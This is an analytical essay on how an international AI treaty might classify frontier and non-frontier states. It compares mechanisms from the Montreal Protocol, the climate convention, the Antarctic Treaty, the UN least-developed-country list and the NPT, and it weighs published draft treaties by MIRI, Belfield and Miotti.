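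The cost C will fall below 6 as the computation needed for a given model falls. A 3-fold fall each year is towards the low end of the published estimates. If C falls at that rate, it will be 2 after a year, and the closed class will no longer deter the state (10 against 8). V may also fall, because a model that led the field last year is worth less commercially. V would fall less if the state wanted a fixed ability, such as the ability to attack a power grid.

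The penalty is the least certain term. Finke assumes that no signatory can halt another's AI development, and that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth more if states with advanced AI keep gaining from trade with states that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain. Alternatively, the signatories could jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and stop development by withholding them. That would reduce V directly, since a state gains little from chips that others can switch off.

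### Automatic change in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time to give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a developing country could delay its compliance by ten years if its yearly consumption of the chemicals in Annex A, the first group that the Protocol controlled, was less than 0.3 kilograms per person. It had to be under that limit when the Protocol took effect for it, or at any later time until 1 January 1999. The original wording, which the Ozone Secretariat also publishes, expressed this cutoff as ten years after the Protocol's entry into force on 1 January 1989.

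The parties have reclassified countries under the consumption test. In 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/4*, they left Cyprus, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates out of the favoured class because each consumed more than 0.3 kilograms per person. The parties moved Malta and Bahrain into it, backdated to 1991, after both supplied figures below the limit. The parties also agreed to revise the other six countries' classification if new data justified it.

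A class that depends on data needs rules for missing and corrected data. The parties adopted some in 1994, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*:

- If a country's data were incomplete, the secretariat could classify it temporarily, for up to two years. A country that sought help with its data could get an extension of up to two more.
- A temporarily classified country would normally lose the favoured status if it did not report its base-year figures within a year of getting approval for its national programme.
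- A country could correct its figures for a past year, but the correction could not change its class for that year.
- A country that moved into the favoured class received only what remained of the ten-year delay.

An AI treaty that counted chips could copy most of this. The rule on corrections would be especially useful, since a government that disliked its class might otherwise falsely claim that it had miscounted. The treaty would need to handle missing reports more carefully, because a state that wants to avoid frontier duties gains by reporting nothing. It should presume that a party with large unexplained chip imports has crossed the line.

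The 0.3-kilogram figure was also a continuing limit. A country in the favoured class that later exceeded it broke a duty under Article 5 but did not automatically change class. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/15*, from 1992, says the parties would consider such cases one by one at the country's request. A committee would look for an amicable solution, which could include a schedule for reducing consumption and technical or financial help. This approach seems well suited to a state that has bought too many chips but poorly suited to one that has secretly trained a frontier model, because a schedule of reductions does not remove what its engineers have learned.

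The other condition, being a developing country, never had a numerical threshold. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/7* records that in 1992 the parties noted a recommendation to judge each application individually rather than adopt criteria for future cases. Georgia, Moldova, South Africa, Kyrgyzstan, Armenia and Turkmenistan all applied between 1996 and 2004. The Protocol therefore combined an exact threshold with a political judgement. An AI treaty would do the same if it required a frontier state to be "responsible" and to hold a certain number of chips.

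Some countries have also left the favoured class. The Ozone Secretariat's *Definitions and classification* lists Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia as having asked to leave between 2000 and 2013. Malta, which had moved into the class in 1993, took on the full obligations in 2004, according to the Secretariat's *Decision XVI/40*. All five had joined the European Union or were preparing to. EU rules on these chemicals were stricter than the Protocol's, so the extra time was no longer much use to them.

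Moving a country against its will has proved much harder. In October 2023 the United States proposed reclassifying China as a developed country under the Protocol. *MOP 35 Highlights* (Kantai, Nyingi and colleagues, 2023) reported that China asked the meeting to delete the item, and that Russia, Brazil and Guinea-Bissau said states should nominate themselves. Kuwait wanted a wider set of indicators than economic growth. Australia and Canada supported keeping the item on the agenda on procedural grounds. The chair kept it on the agenda in brackets, pending informal talks. Kantai and colleagues noted that every earlier reclassification had involved self-nomination.

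Self-nomination would work badly for frontier AI. States that wanted the privileges would nominate themselves, but a state whose companies profit from publishing model weights would stay silent to avoid the transfer duty. An AI treaty would have to let an inspector or another party start the process. This rule would have to be in the treaty from the beginning, because parties are unlikely to agree to it once they know which country is next.

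### Votes in the climate convention and Antarctica

The 1992 UN climate convention assigns countries to groups by name. Annex I lists the industrialised countries, which accepted commitments to limit their emissions. Annex II lists the richer members of that group, which also have to help pay for developing countries' efforts. The conference of the parties can amend the lists, but only with the approval of the country concerned. In 1997 it deleted Czechoslovakia, which no longer existed, from Annex I and added several countries with their agreement, including Croatia, the Czech Republic, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Slovakia, according to the UNFCCC's *Amendments to the list in Annex I to the Convention*.

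A wrong classification can keep a state out of a treaty for years, as it did with Turkey. The negotiators put Turkey in both annexes because it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Turkey objected that it was much poorer than the others in Annex II and stayed out of the convention. In 2001 the conference removed it from Annex II and recognised that its circumstances differed from those of other Annex I countries. Turkey joined in 2004, twelve years after governments had adopted the text. In twelve years, a state wrongly classified under an AI treaty might go from importing chips to leading the field.

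The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 lets states earn a higher status. Its twelve original signatories are permanent consultative parties, which means they take part in decisions. Under Article IX, a state that joins later has the same right "during such times as" it shows its interest in Antarctica through substantial scientific research there, for example by building a station or sending an expedition. The existing consultative parties decide by consensus whether a state has done enough.

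Seventeen more states had gained this status by 2014. India, which the NPT's cutoff date had excluded from the class of nuclear-weapon states, gained it in September 1983, the month after it joined the Antarctic Treaty, having already sent expeditions. Admission also requires consensus, so any existing member can block a candidate, and in 2024 the members could not agree to admit either Canada or Belarus. If an AI treaty used the same procedure, States A and B could easily end up blocking each other's friends.

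A more basic problem with copying the Antarctic Treaty is that offering a vote to any state that built frontier AI would encourage what non-frontier states promise not to do. In Antarctica, by contrast, the chance of a vote encouraged governments to do polar research, which the treaty's founders wanted. The Antarctic method would make more sense if states earned a say through something useful, such as running inspections or protecting weights from theft.

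### Duties for a state that stays in its class

Kazakhstan's position in the climate system is close to that of a state that takes on a duty without changing class. Kazakhstan proposed in 1999 that the parties add it to Annex I, but they never did. In 2000 it used a clause that lets any country accept the main Annex I commitments by notifying the convention's depositary. It later joined the Kyoto Protocol and counts as an Annex I country under the protocol, but not under the convention itself. Evidently, a country can be classed differently for different purposes without the system breaking down.

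The Montreal Protocol also treated a country's status separately from the benefits that came with it. Under the 1994 rules, if the parties first classified a developing country outside the favoured group and later moved it in, the country did not have to pay into the Protocol's fund. But the parties urged it not to ask the fund for money for its national programme, unless the first classification had relied on incomplete data and proved wrong.

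In these cases the countries wanted the new position, or at least agreed to it. A duty not to transfer has to bind even a state that does not want it. If the duty began only when a state crossed the line, a state could avoid it by hiding the crossing, and T in the inequality would become a reason for secrecy. A non-transfer promise that binds every party from signing, as suggested earlier, avoids this. Crossing would then add only the duties that make sense for a state with something to guard, such as storing weights securely and admitting inspectors.

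An illustrative clause, not taken from any published draft, might read: "A Party that meets the criteria in Annex 1 shall apply the security measures in Annex 2 from the date of the Agency's finding. The finding does not make that Party a frontier State or excuse any breach." The last sentence would let inspectors impose safeguards immediately, however long the parties argued about the breach.

### Two thresholds and two reviews

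A single threshold causes problems for a state that keeps moving above and below it. The United Nations has dealt with this since 1971 in its list of least developed countries, whose members receive trade preferences and other help. A committee of 24 experts reviews the list every three years, using income per person, a human assets index (health and education) and an index of vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks.

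Leaving the UN's list of least developed countries is harder than joining it. UN DESA's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024) says this is intentional, to stop countries from moving on and off the list because of short-term fluctuations.

| | Joining the list | Leaving the list |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria the country must meet | All three | Normally two |
| Human assets index | 60 or below | 66 or above |
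| Vulnerability index | 36 or above | 32 or below |
| Reviews | One | Two in a row |
| Takes effect | Immediately | After a preparatory period, normally three years |
| Country's consent | Required | Not required |

The two pairs of index thresholds that UN DESA (2023) set out for the 2024 review each have a gap between the entry and exit scores. A country with a human assets score of 63, for example, can neither join nor leave on that criterion. The committee may also recommend that a country leave on income alone, if its income per person is more than three times the normal exit threshold and looks sustainable.

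The second review has caught reversals. In 2024 the committee found that Angola, Timor-Leste and Zambia no longer met the exit criteria, according to the United Nations' *Previous Triennial Reviews and Graduation Decisions*. The committee has also declined to add countries whose poor results it considered temporary, including Cameroon in 1997 and Ghana in 2000.

The same method would work for chips. Suppose a treaty admits a state to the frontier class when it has 1.2 million H100e and removes it only when its stock falls below 0.8 million. The next table shows how an imaginary state would be classified at seven reviews under this rule and under a single threshold of 1 million.

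| Review | Stock (million H100e) | Single line at 1 million | In at 1.2, out below 0.8 | The same, after two reviews in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | Out | Out | Out |
| 2 | 1.1 | In | Out | Out |
| 3 | 0.9 | Out | Out | Out |
| 4 | 1.1 | In | Out | Out |
| 5 | 1.3 | In | In | Out |
| 6 | 1.3 | In | In | In |
| 7 | 0.9 | Out | In | In |

With the single line the state changes class four times, and with separate thresholds only once. The gap between the thresholds also makes counting errors less likely to change a state's class. If a state has exactly 1 million H100e and the inspectors' count is typically off by 10 per cent in either direction, each count is equally likely to fall above or below a line at 1 million. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that a count exceeds 1.2 million is about 2 per cent, and the chance that two in a row do is about one in 2,000.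 That last figure is optimistic because it assumes that the errors are unrelated, whereas inspectors who miss a hidden site in one review will probably miss it in the next.

Separate entry and exit thresholds would also help with a capability test. A single six-month threshold would have moved China in and out of the class, since its lag has ranged from 4 to 14 months. If a state entered when its lag fell to six months and left only when it reached fifteen, China would have entered once and stayed.

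Two states with the same number of chips could then belong to different classes. A state that had fallen to 1 million H100e would still be a frontier state, while one that had grown to 1 million would not yet be. Governments have accepted this on the UN list, where the higher bar for leaving protects countries from losing help too early. They might accept it less readily if only the state that once had more chips had a veto.

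The UN's timetable would be too slow for AI. A country needs at least six years to leave the list after it first meets the criteria, with three years until the second review and three to prepare. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will be about 240 times as large after six years. Even six months between reviews would be long for a state like E, which grows at OpenAI's recent pace and roughly doubles its stock in that time.

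A treaty could deal with this by attaching different consequences to each review. A state would take on the security duties after the first review that put it above the line, and would receive any privileges only after the second. The duties would then begin before the stock had doubled, and a state put above the line by mistake would face only some paperwork and a visit from inspectors.

The treaty would also need to adapt the UN's rules on consent. UN DESA records that Zimbabwe met the criteria for joining the list of least developed countries in five reviews between 2006 and 2018 and refused each time. A state should likewise be free to refuse frontier privileges, but not the duty to guard a dangerous model.

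Bangladesh's case suggests that states will hold on to a class they find useful. Bangladesh was due to leave the list on 24 November 2026. In June its finance ministry said the committee had found that the country significantly exceeded the thresholds on all three measures and had very little risk of falling back soon, according to Xinhua's *Bangladesh granted 3 more years for LDC graduation*. The committee still accepted a delay. The General Assembly then extended the deadline to November 2029, eleven years after the process began, and also gave Nepal three more years, according to Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026). Both countries would have lost duty-free access to European markets. Laos, which had the same departure date, left on schedule, according to the WTO (2026).

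Bangladesh had economic reasons for requesting the delay, and nobody suffered much from it. But Bangladesh got the delay even though its consent was not legally required, and a state with frontier AI would have far more bargaining power.

### States D and E under each rule

The table shows what would happen to State D, which relies on distillation and rented chips, and to fast-growing State E under each test and each rule.

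| | Does it cross? | Closed class | Automatic change | Vote | Duty without privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and E, cutoff date | Never, since the date has passed | Breach if they develop frontier AI | No effect | No effect, unless a vote can waive the date | Needs a second test to start the duty |
| D, compute holdings | Only if rented chips count | Must give up some rentals if the treaty caps chips | Frontier state for as long as it rents | Its landlords' governments may object | Duty could end with the rental, though D keeps the model |
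| D, demonstrated capability | Yes, perhaps soon | Breach, though D can hide a copy of the weights | Frontier state, with a right to help from A | Depends heavily on A, whose models it copied | Must guard the model, but gets no help |
| E, compute holdings | After about two years at a fixed line | Breach only if the treaty caps chips | Frontier state without a leading model | Council can ask what the chips are for | Inspections start before E has a model |
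| E, demonstrated capability | When its own developer trains a qualifying model | Breach | Frontier state, and others have a reason to follow | Council can examine its safeguards first | Must guard the model, but gets no help |

A treaty that defines frontier AI states by a fixed date needs a second definition to cover states that acquire dangerous technology later. For instance, it could apply the security duties to any party whose developer completes a training run above the original threshold after that date.

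Automatic change with a capability test would suit D best, because distillation makes C small and crossing would give D lawful access to help from the states whose models it had copied. Automatic change with a chip count would suit E, which could join the class by buying chips. If drafters want to discourage both, the strict version of the duty without privileges seems the best of the four. It keeps the penalty, offers no new status, and still covers a state that crosses anyway. A compute test would start the duty earlier for E, while a capability test would be more reliable for D, so the treaty could let either one trigger it.

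This combination offers little to a state that thinks its place in the lower class is unfair. Such a state may leave the treaty, and the duty would then have to still apply after it left.

### Crossing by accident or through a company

A state can cross the line without trying to build frontier AI. E's hospitals and banks might buy enough chips to exceed it, or a new conversion rate might raise the H100-equivalent value of chips that E already owns. Under a capability test, a model might pass months after its release because testers had found a better way to prompt it.

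It would be unreasonable to punish these states as if they had hidden a training run. The inequality assumes that a government chooses to cross the line, and a penalty cannot deter something nobody planned. An illustrative clause, not from any published draft, might read: "A Party that meets the criteria without having trained a controlled model shall, within 90 days, reduce its holdings or place them under inspection." If a model turned out to be more capable than expected, the treaty would instead need to require immediate security measures, since the weights might already be on many computers.

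A developer's relocation or sale can also move a state across the line. If the attribution rule follows the headquarters of a developer's ultimate parent, State C could acquire a frontier model by persuading one of A's developers to move there. C's investment fund could get the same result by buying the developer, as Google did with DeepMind, even if the staff stayed in A.

If the company took its weights to C, A would have breached its non-transfer obligation regardless of C's class. If the weights and staff stayed in A and only the shares changed hands, the position would be less clear, because C would nominally own the model but A could still stop the company from exporting it.

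The treaty could freeze the attribution of existing models, so that a developer would still count for its old state until the Council approved the move. This would stop C from quickly buying frontier status. It would also give A some control over where its companies could go, which C would dislike. However, the freeze should not delay C's security duties if the weights are on C's territory.

### When a state outside the treaty catches up

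None of the four rules binds a state that never signed. If such a state builds frontier AI, the parties can offer it a place in the treaty, pressure it from outside, or drop their own limits to stay ahead. If the frontier class is closed, they can offer only non-frontier status, and India and Pakistan refused the equivalent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If status changes automatically, they could offer frontier status, but a state would then do better to build the technology first and join afterwards. A separate protocol containing only the transfer duty might attract an outsider that did not want to be labelled a non-frontier state.

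Finke considers how quickly parties would need to react under an agreement that caps the computation anyone may use to train a model. In his scenario, a non-signatory that was far behind has obtained enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The signatories want to be free of the limit in time to keep their lead. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, but the fastest actual time for a frontier facility is about 4 months. Finke therefore recommends letting parties withdraw on four months' notice. That is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

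The argument assumes that the signatories cannot reliably predict or prevent the outsider's growth, and that construction does not get faster. Lowering the limit could itself speed up construction, since a smaller permitted training run needs a smaller building. The timing also depends on how soon the signatories notice the site. If they discovered it two months after work began, they would remain under the limit for two months after it opened.

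That delay might matter less than it seems, because the outsider still has to train its model. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about five months on 100,000 H100s, while a signatory with 1 million could do it in two weeks. The signatory could leave the agreement two months late and still finish first, if the agreement had let it keep its chips.

A short notice period also helps a party that wants to cross the line. E could give notice, build its data centre while the four months ran, and train its model as a non-party without breaking the treaty. The pL term in the inequality would shrink to whatever E lost by leaving. A longer period would restrain E for longer, but it would also restrain the parties that needed to respond to an outsider. Finke recommends the withdrawal clause mainly because some capable state might stay outside, and would leave it out if there were no such state.

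Drafters could ease this conflict by limiting what a departing state may do. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a 2017 agreement that no nuclear-armed state has signed, a withdrawing party that is at war remains bound until the war ends. An AI treaty could similarly release a party from limits on its own training but hold it permanently to its promise not to transfer models it acquired as a member.

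If the treaty had no withdrawal clause, a party might turn to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets the rules for treaties. Article 62 allows a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations that remain. Finke suggests that this would likely apply if a non-signatory gained a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories.

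It could meet the last two conditions. A state might well agree to limit its AI only because no dangerous rival was free to continue, and if such a rival emerged, keeping to the limit could guarantee the state's defeat. The condition about foresight is harder to meet, because anyone negotiating an AI treaty would think about states that might refuse to sign, and a clause on states that cross the line would prove in writing that they had. Courts have also been reluctant to accept this argument. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use it to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia about dams on the Danube, and said that it should succeed only in exceptional cases.

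Article 62 would also be no help to most states that cross the line, because a party cannot rely on a change that it caused by breaking the treaty. The other parties could respond to its breach under Article 60, which in some cases lets them suspend their own obligations after a serious violation. A state invoking either article must normally notify the others and wait at least three months, which is nearly as long as Finke's notice period. The legal dispute might still be unresolved then. A specific clause on outsiders would be much more dependable.

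### Frontier states that fall behind

A frontier state can also fall below the line. Its companies may fall behind competitors, a foreign buyer may take over its only leading developer, or an export ban may leave it short of chips. Under a relative threshold, faster growth elsewhere is enough to put it below the line.

An NPT-style definition would let a state that falls below the line keep its frontier status permanently. The state would then have no reason to race to protect its rank, and its transfer duty would never lapse. But it would also keep a veto that it may no longer deserve, and the list of frontier states would gradually become inaccurate. The Antarctic Treaty's terms avoid this problem for states that joined later, since they keep their rights only while they do substantial research, but none of them has lost its status.

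Automatic demotion would be dangerous if the transfer duty applied only to frontier states. A demoted state would still have everything its developers had built, but it would be released from the duty just when its struggling companies most needed buyers. Last year's leading model would be valuable to State E. The duty should therefore continue after demotion, along with the rules on storing weights.

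The treaty would also have to specify what happens to a demoted state's models. Non-frontier states promise not to develop frontier AI, so the state might have to stop work in progress. It would probably refuse to delete the models it already had, and it could reasonably keep them subject to inspection. Requiring it to stop new development would be much harder, especially if it was trying to catch up again. In the inequality, a demoted state would lose both S and part of V, and it might spend heavily or withdraw from the treaty to avoid that.

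The prospect of demotion could worsen a race even among the leaders. If State B knew it would lose its veto by falling fifteen months behind, its government would press developers to release models quickly and perhaps to skip safety tests. Drafters could reduce this pressure by letting founding members leave the class only at their own request, as Malta and the others did under the Montreal Protocol. But those countries gave up an advantage that no longer mattered to them. A declining AI power would probably value its veto more as its models fell behind, since the veto would be one of its few remaining ways to influence the leaders.

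## The case against two classes, and drafts that do without them

A treaty needs rules for promotion and demotion only if it has two classes of state. The argument for having them goes roughly like this:

1. A few states already have frontier AI.
2. They will not give it up.
3. Each further state that acquires it makes the world more dangerous.
4. The treaty should therefore let the present holders keep frontier AI and forbid it to everyone else.

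The fourth step does not quite follow from the first three, because the states outside the class also have to agree to stay outside it. Most states did agree to this in the NPT. Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies that treaty, is among the critics of nuclear analogies for AI, and parts of the argument are weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons.

### Would the holders give it up?

The first step is true for now if the few states are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. That lead is substantial, but a third country could still reach today's frontier before governments finish ratifying the treaty. A defender of two classes can answer that the leaders will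 have advanced further by then, but this is true only if the treaty lets them keep developing, which is the part other governments are most likely to resent.

States have given up valuable weapons before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than four thousand warheads. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every party and requires those with stockpiles to destroy them. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in 2023.

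But chemical weapons mattered little to countries that also had nuclear ones. Frontier models earn money and write software, so a government would lose far more by giving them up. A developer would also find it very hard to prove that it had deleted every copy of the weights. The second step is therefore strong for existing models but weaker for future ones, because a state that refuses to delete what it has might still agree to build nothing stronger if its rivals did the same.

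### Danger from inside the class

Whether the spread of frontier AI to more states adds danger depends on the risk. It does if someone might use a model to make a biological weapon, because each additional state with such a model adds people who might misuse it and servers from which thieves might copy it. But if the worry is that a developer will lose control of a system smarter than people, the leading state is the most likely to cause the disaster, and a two-class treaty leaves it free to continue. Finke assumes that the important risks threaten all of humanity, not only the states that develop AI. If so, a treaty could keep every other country out of the frontier class and still do nothing to prevent a loss of control in the leading state.

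The holders could also do harm on purpose. Scholars who worry about concentrated power point to mass surveillance, propaganda and repression. A closed class would also remove competitors that might otherwise keep its members in check. India made a similar complaint about the growth of nuclear arsenals.

The best reply is that a small upper class makes restraint easier to negotiate. Two governments can agree on a training limit more readily than twenty can, and each has fewer rivals to watch. This is a good reason to limit the spread of frontier AI first, provided that limits on the states that already have it follow, but the NPT has a poor record of bringing about such limits. An AI treaty could avoid this problem by limiting the frontier states' training from the start. But much of the reason for an upper class would then disappear, because the other parties could accept the same limit.

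### What excluded states could ask for

The NPT offered its non-nuclear parties something in return. In Article IV, the parties recognise that each of them has a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and they promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. In Article VI, they promise to negotiate on disarmament. In June 1968 the UN Security Council also welcomed statements by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union that they would support immediate help for a non-nuclear party threatened with nuclear attack.

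AI's benefits are harder to share than nuclear energy's without sharing the technology itself. The owner of a reactor under inspection would need years to turn it into a source of bombs, but a model that helps a bank find and repair flaws in its software can find the same flaws for a thief. Frontier states could keep the weights and sell access over the internet, but customers would depend on a supplier that could cut them off. A determined customer could also use the model's answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument that sharing benefits may also appeal to the leading states as a way to increase their share of the world market. An excluded state might reasonably regard such sharing as an ordinary sale.

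Some states would also need far more compensation than others. State E probably could not build a frontier model for several years, so it would give up little by promising not to, and cheap access to State A's models might more than make up for it. State B's companies already sell frontier models, so no amount of access is likely to satisfy it, and it has to be in the upper class. State D is a harder case because it has a developer worth protecting but not enough power to insist on a place in the upper class.

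A promise of restraint would be stronger if it had a deadline. An illustrative clause, not taken from any published draft, might read: "If the frontier States have not agreed on a limit to their own training within three years, the ban on developing frontier AI shall cease to bind the other Parties." Unlike Article VI of the NPT, this would give the frontier states a reason to negotiate. But it would also let any frontier state end the ban by refusing to agree, and states near the frontier might spend the three years preparing to develop frontier AI.

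Finke sees the same weakness in any fixed time limit, since developers who expected an agreement to lapse would prepare for that day. Finke still recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out how development could safely continue. With such a limit, excluded states would at least know that the drafters did not intend the freeze to be permanent. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

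### Washington, Beijing and second place

Neither of the two leading governments has publicly proposed a two-class treaty. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government declared that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold other countries back. Joining the upper class of an AI treaty would be awkward after these statements, although China has belonged to the NPT's upper class since 1992 with little apparent difficulty.

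The United States objects to international control in general. The White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. That September Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The two governments agreed to an AI dialogue a year later, which showed that they were willing to discuss accidents, but agreeing on which countries may have the technology would be a much larger step.

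Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that China will not accept permanent second place. A two-class treaty would not have to put China in that position. If China is a frontier state, and frontier states may keep developing AI, Chinese companies can still overtake American ones. Salib's claim is a bigger problem for a treaty that stops development everywhere, because it would make permanent any lead that exists when it takes effect. Finke assumes that the United States leads by about seven months.

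### One training limit for every party

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the most detailed draft without classes. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Every party would face the same training limits, with a ban above 10^24 FLOP and approval required above 10^22. Developers could use up to 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. The draft would also restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

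These limits would be the same for every party, but the parties would start from unequal positions. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much computation as any state could use to train a new model, and its owner could keep running it. State E could run models whose weights others had published, since the drafters concede that nobody can prevent this, but the owners of closed models would not have to share them.

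Better algorithms could eventually close the gap. If the computation needed to train a given model fell 3-fold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match Grok 4 in a little under six years. The research restrictions they propose are meant to stop such progress, so the restrictions would protect the leaders' advantage as well as everyone's safety.

If China were seven months behind at signing, it would therefore stay behind throughout the halt. Its government might accept this if it expected to lose the race anyway or believed the race would end in disaster for both sides. The gap would also matter less during a halt, because the leader could not lawfully use its better models to build still better ones. Drafters could remove the gap by making developers retire every model stronger than the second country's best, but American companies would then lose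 products they already sell.

The agreement does draw a line between its parties and everyone else. Parties may own large clusters of AI chips under supervision, while the draft presumes that they will refuse to sell chips to outsiders. Any state can join by signing, which makes this line fairer than a cutoff date that has already passed. But signing would not be an entirely free choice, because a state that refused would lose its supply of chips. If it tried to build superintelligence, the draft would allow parties to respond with sanctions, cyber operations and, as a last resort, military force. Every party would have this right to use force, but few could use it against the United States or China.

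### Who governs the agreement

The inequality is plainer in the agreement's institutions. An Executive Council governs the agreement, and MIRI says its only members at first would be the United States and China, and that others might never join. Both countries must consent to any new measure, and either can veto a decision by the technical body that runs the monitoring.

Another version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, spreads power more widely. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the same institute. This version is undated but is probably the earlier one. Both set the same training limits.

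| | Book version | US–China version |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the parties elect | The United States and China at first |
| Inspecting a suspected site at short notice | A majority of the Council must approve | Every Council member must approve |
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency reviews them, and 30 days of silence normally counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
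| Selling chip-making equipment to another party | The agency assesses the risk | Every Council member must approve |
| Interviewing researchers to check the research ban | The agency does it | The United States and China do it |
| Amending the agreement | Any party can block a change | The Council alone decides |

Under the US–China version, a French laboratory would need permission from two foreign governments for a fairly modest training run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. The United States and China could each block a short-notice inspection of their own sites, but Brazil could not. The technical body would also have to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it received, unfiltered.

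The US–China version is less equal than the NPT in one respect, because two governments could change the duties of every other party. An amendment to the NPT needs a majority of the parties and binds only those that ratify it. Under the US–China version, a party that objected to a change could leave on 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

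Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that it reflects who has power over AI, and that an agreement with fewer decision-makers can adapt faster. Speed matters because a compute threshold can go out of date within months. But both versions let the director of the monitoring body make immediate threshold changes that last 30 days, so the agreement could react quickly even with a larger council.

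The argument from power is harder to answer. Under the book version, eight of the fifteen members could send inspectors to an American data centre even if the US government objected, and it is hard to imagine the US Senate accepting this. The permanent seats are not very fair either. They would go to the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, so Russia would keep its seat however weak its AI industry became, while India would have to stand for election.

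The veto over inspections is also a practical weakness, because the two countries that could refuse a surprise inspection, the United States and China, are the most able to build superintelligence. The draft makes up for this in part, since every party's declared chip clusters would be under continuous monitoring and the two countries would also run their own verification through their intelligence services. They would probably watch each other more closely than any international agency could, but other parties would have to trust their conclusions.

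Even routine monitoring could favour the leaders. The draft would let sensitive sites, such as military data centres, limit foreign inspectors' physical access and rely more on automated checks. The largest military powers would presumably have most of these sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that differences in monitoring could weaken support for the agreement if governments saw them as unfair.

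MIRI expects that governments would adopt the agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then open secure channels between officials and tell each other about major training runs before negotiating limits that they could verify. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 would fit the early part of this plan. Other countries would join later, so they would face much the same choice as they did in 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union presented a joint text of the NPT.

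### Chips for states that comply

Belfield would sort states by how they regulate AI. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. The underlying national rules might require developers to assess risks before a large training run, protect model weights from theft and submit their models to outside tests. A state that lost access to chips could regain it by complying again.

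State E could therefore grow as fast as it liked if it followed the same rules as State A. It would not have to cross a line between classes, because its right to buy chips would depend on its conduct, not its size. The threat to withhold chips could work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state cannot stay at the frontier by stockpiling them.

The agreement could develop gradually from existing export controls. It would start with a register of advanced chips, which Belfield thinks reports from six companies could support. Members would then add audits and a record of who has held each chip, followed by security features in the chips themselves. They would withhold chips from states that stayed outside the agency only in the last phase.

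Although a state's legal status would depend on its compliance, its chance of escaping the sanction would depend on its place in the supply chain. Belfield points out that the most important companies in that chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and treats all five as allies. If Saudi Arabia broke the safeguards, the suppliers could stop its imports fairly easily. If the United States broke them, the other four would have to act against the country that designs most of the chips and that they rely on for their defence.

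Belfield concedes that critics could say the agreement divides states unfairly, as they have said of the NPT, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent limits on their access. The agency would probably start without China. Belfield replies that export controls already cut China off from advanced chips, whereas the agreement would offer it a way to regain access. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Washington has since allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip and Chinese companies are making more of their own chips. Beijing might also be reluctant to seek a certificate from an agency its rivals had founded.

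The same paper proposes that a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies carry out frontier training runs and eventually absorb the remaining projects. If both plans went ahead, any compliant state could buy chips, but the most advanced models would come from a partnership that many of those states had not joined. The partnership would in effect be an upper class, even though the treaty itself would not create one.

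### Rules for models instead of states

A treaty can also regulate AI systems without distinguishing the states that are ahead. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes that every party prohibit the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, whether civilian or military. Systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would need safeguards such as outside audits. The lower threshold is low enough that a single H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated speed would pass it in about a month.

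The ban on possession makes this draft more equal than the agreement between Washington and Beijing. Belfield puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twenty times the limit, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw a model it was already selling. No country would keep a lead from before the treaty. But the countries whose signatures matter most would have to give up the most, and they are the least likely to do so.

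Miotti borrows some of the NPT's promises and applies them to every party. The parties would negotiate in good faith to end an AI arms race and work together to share the benefits of safe AI. As in the NPT, neither promise has a timetable.

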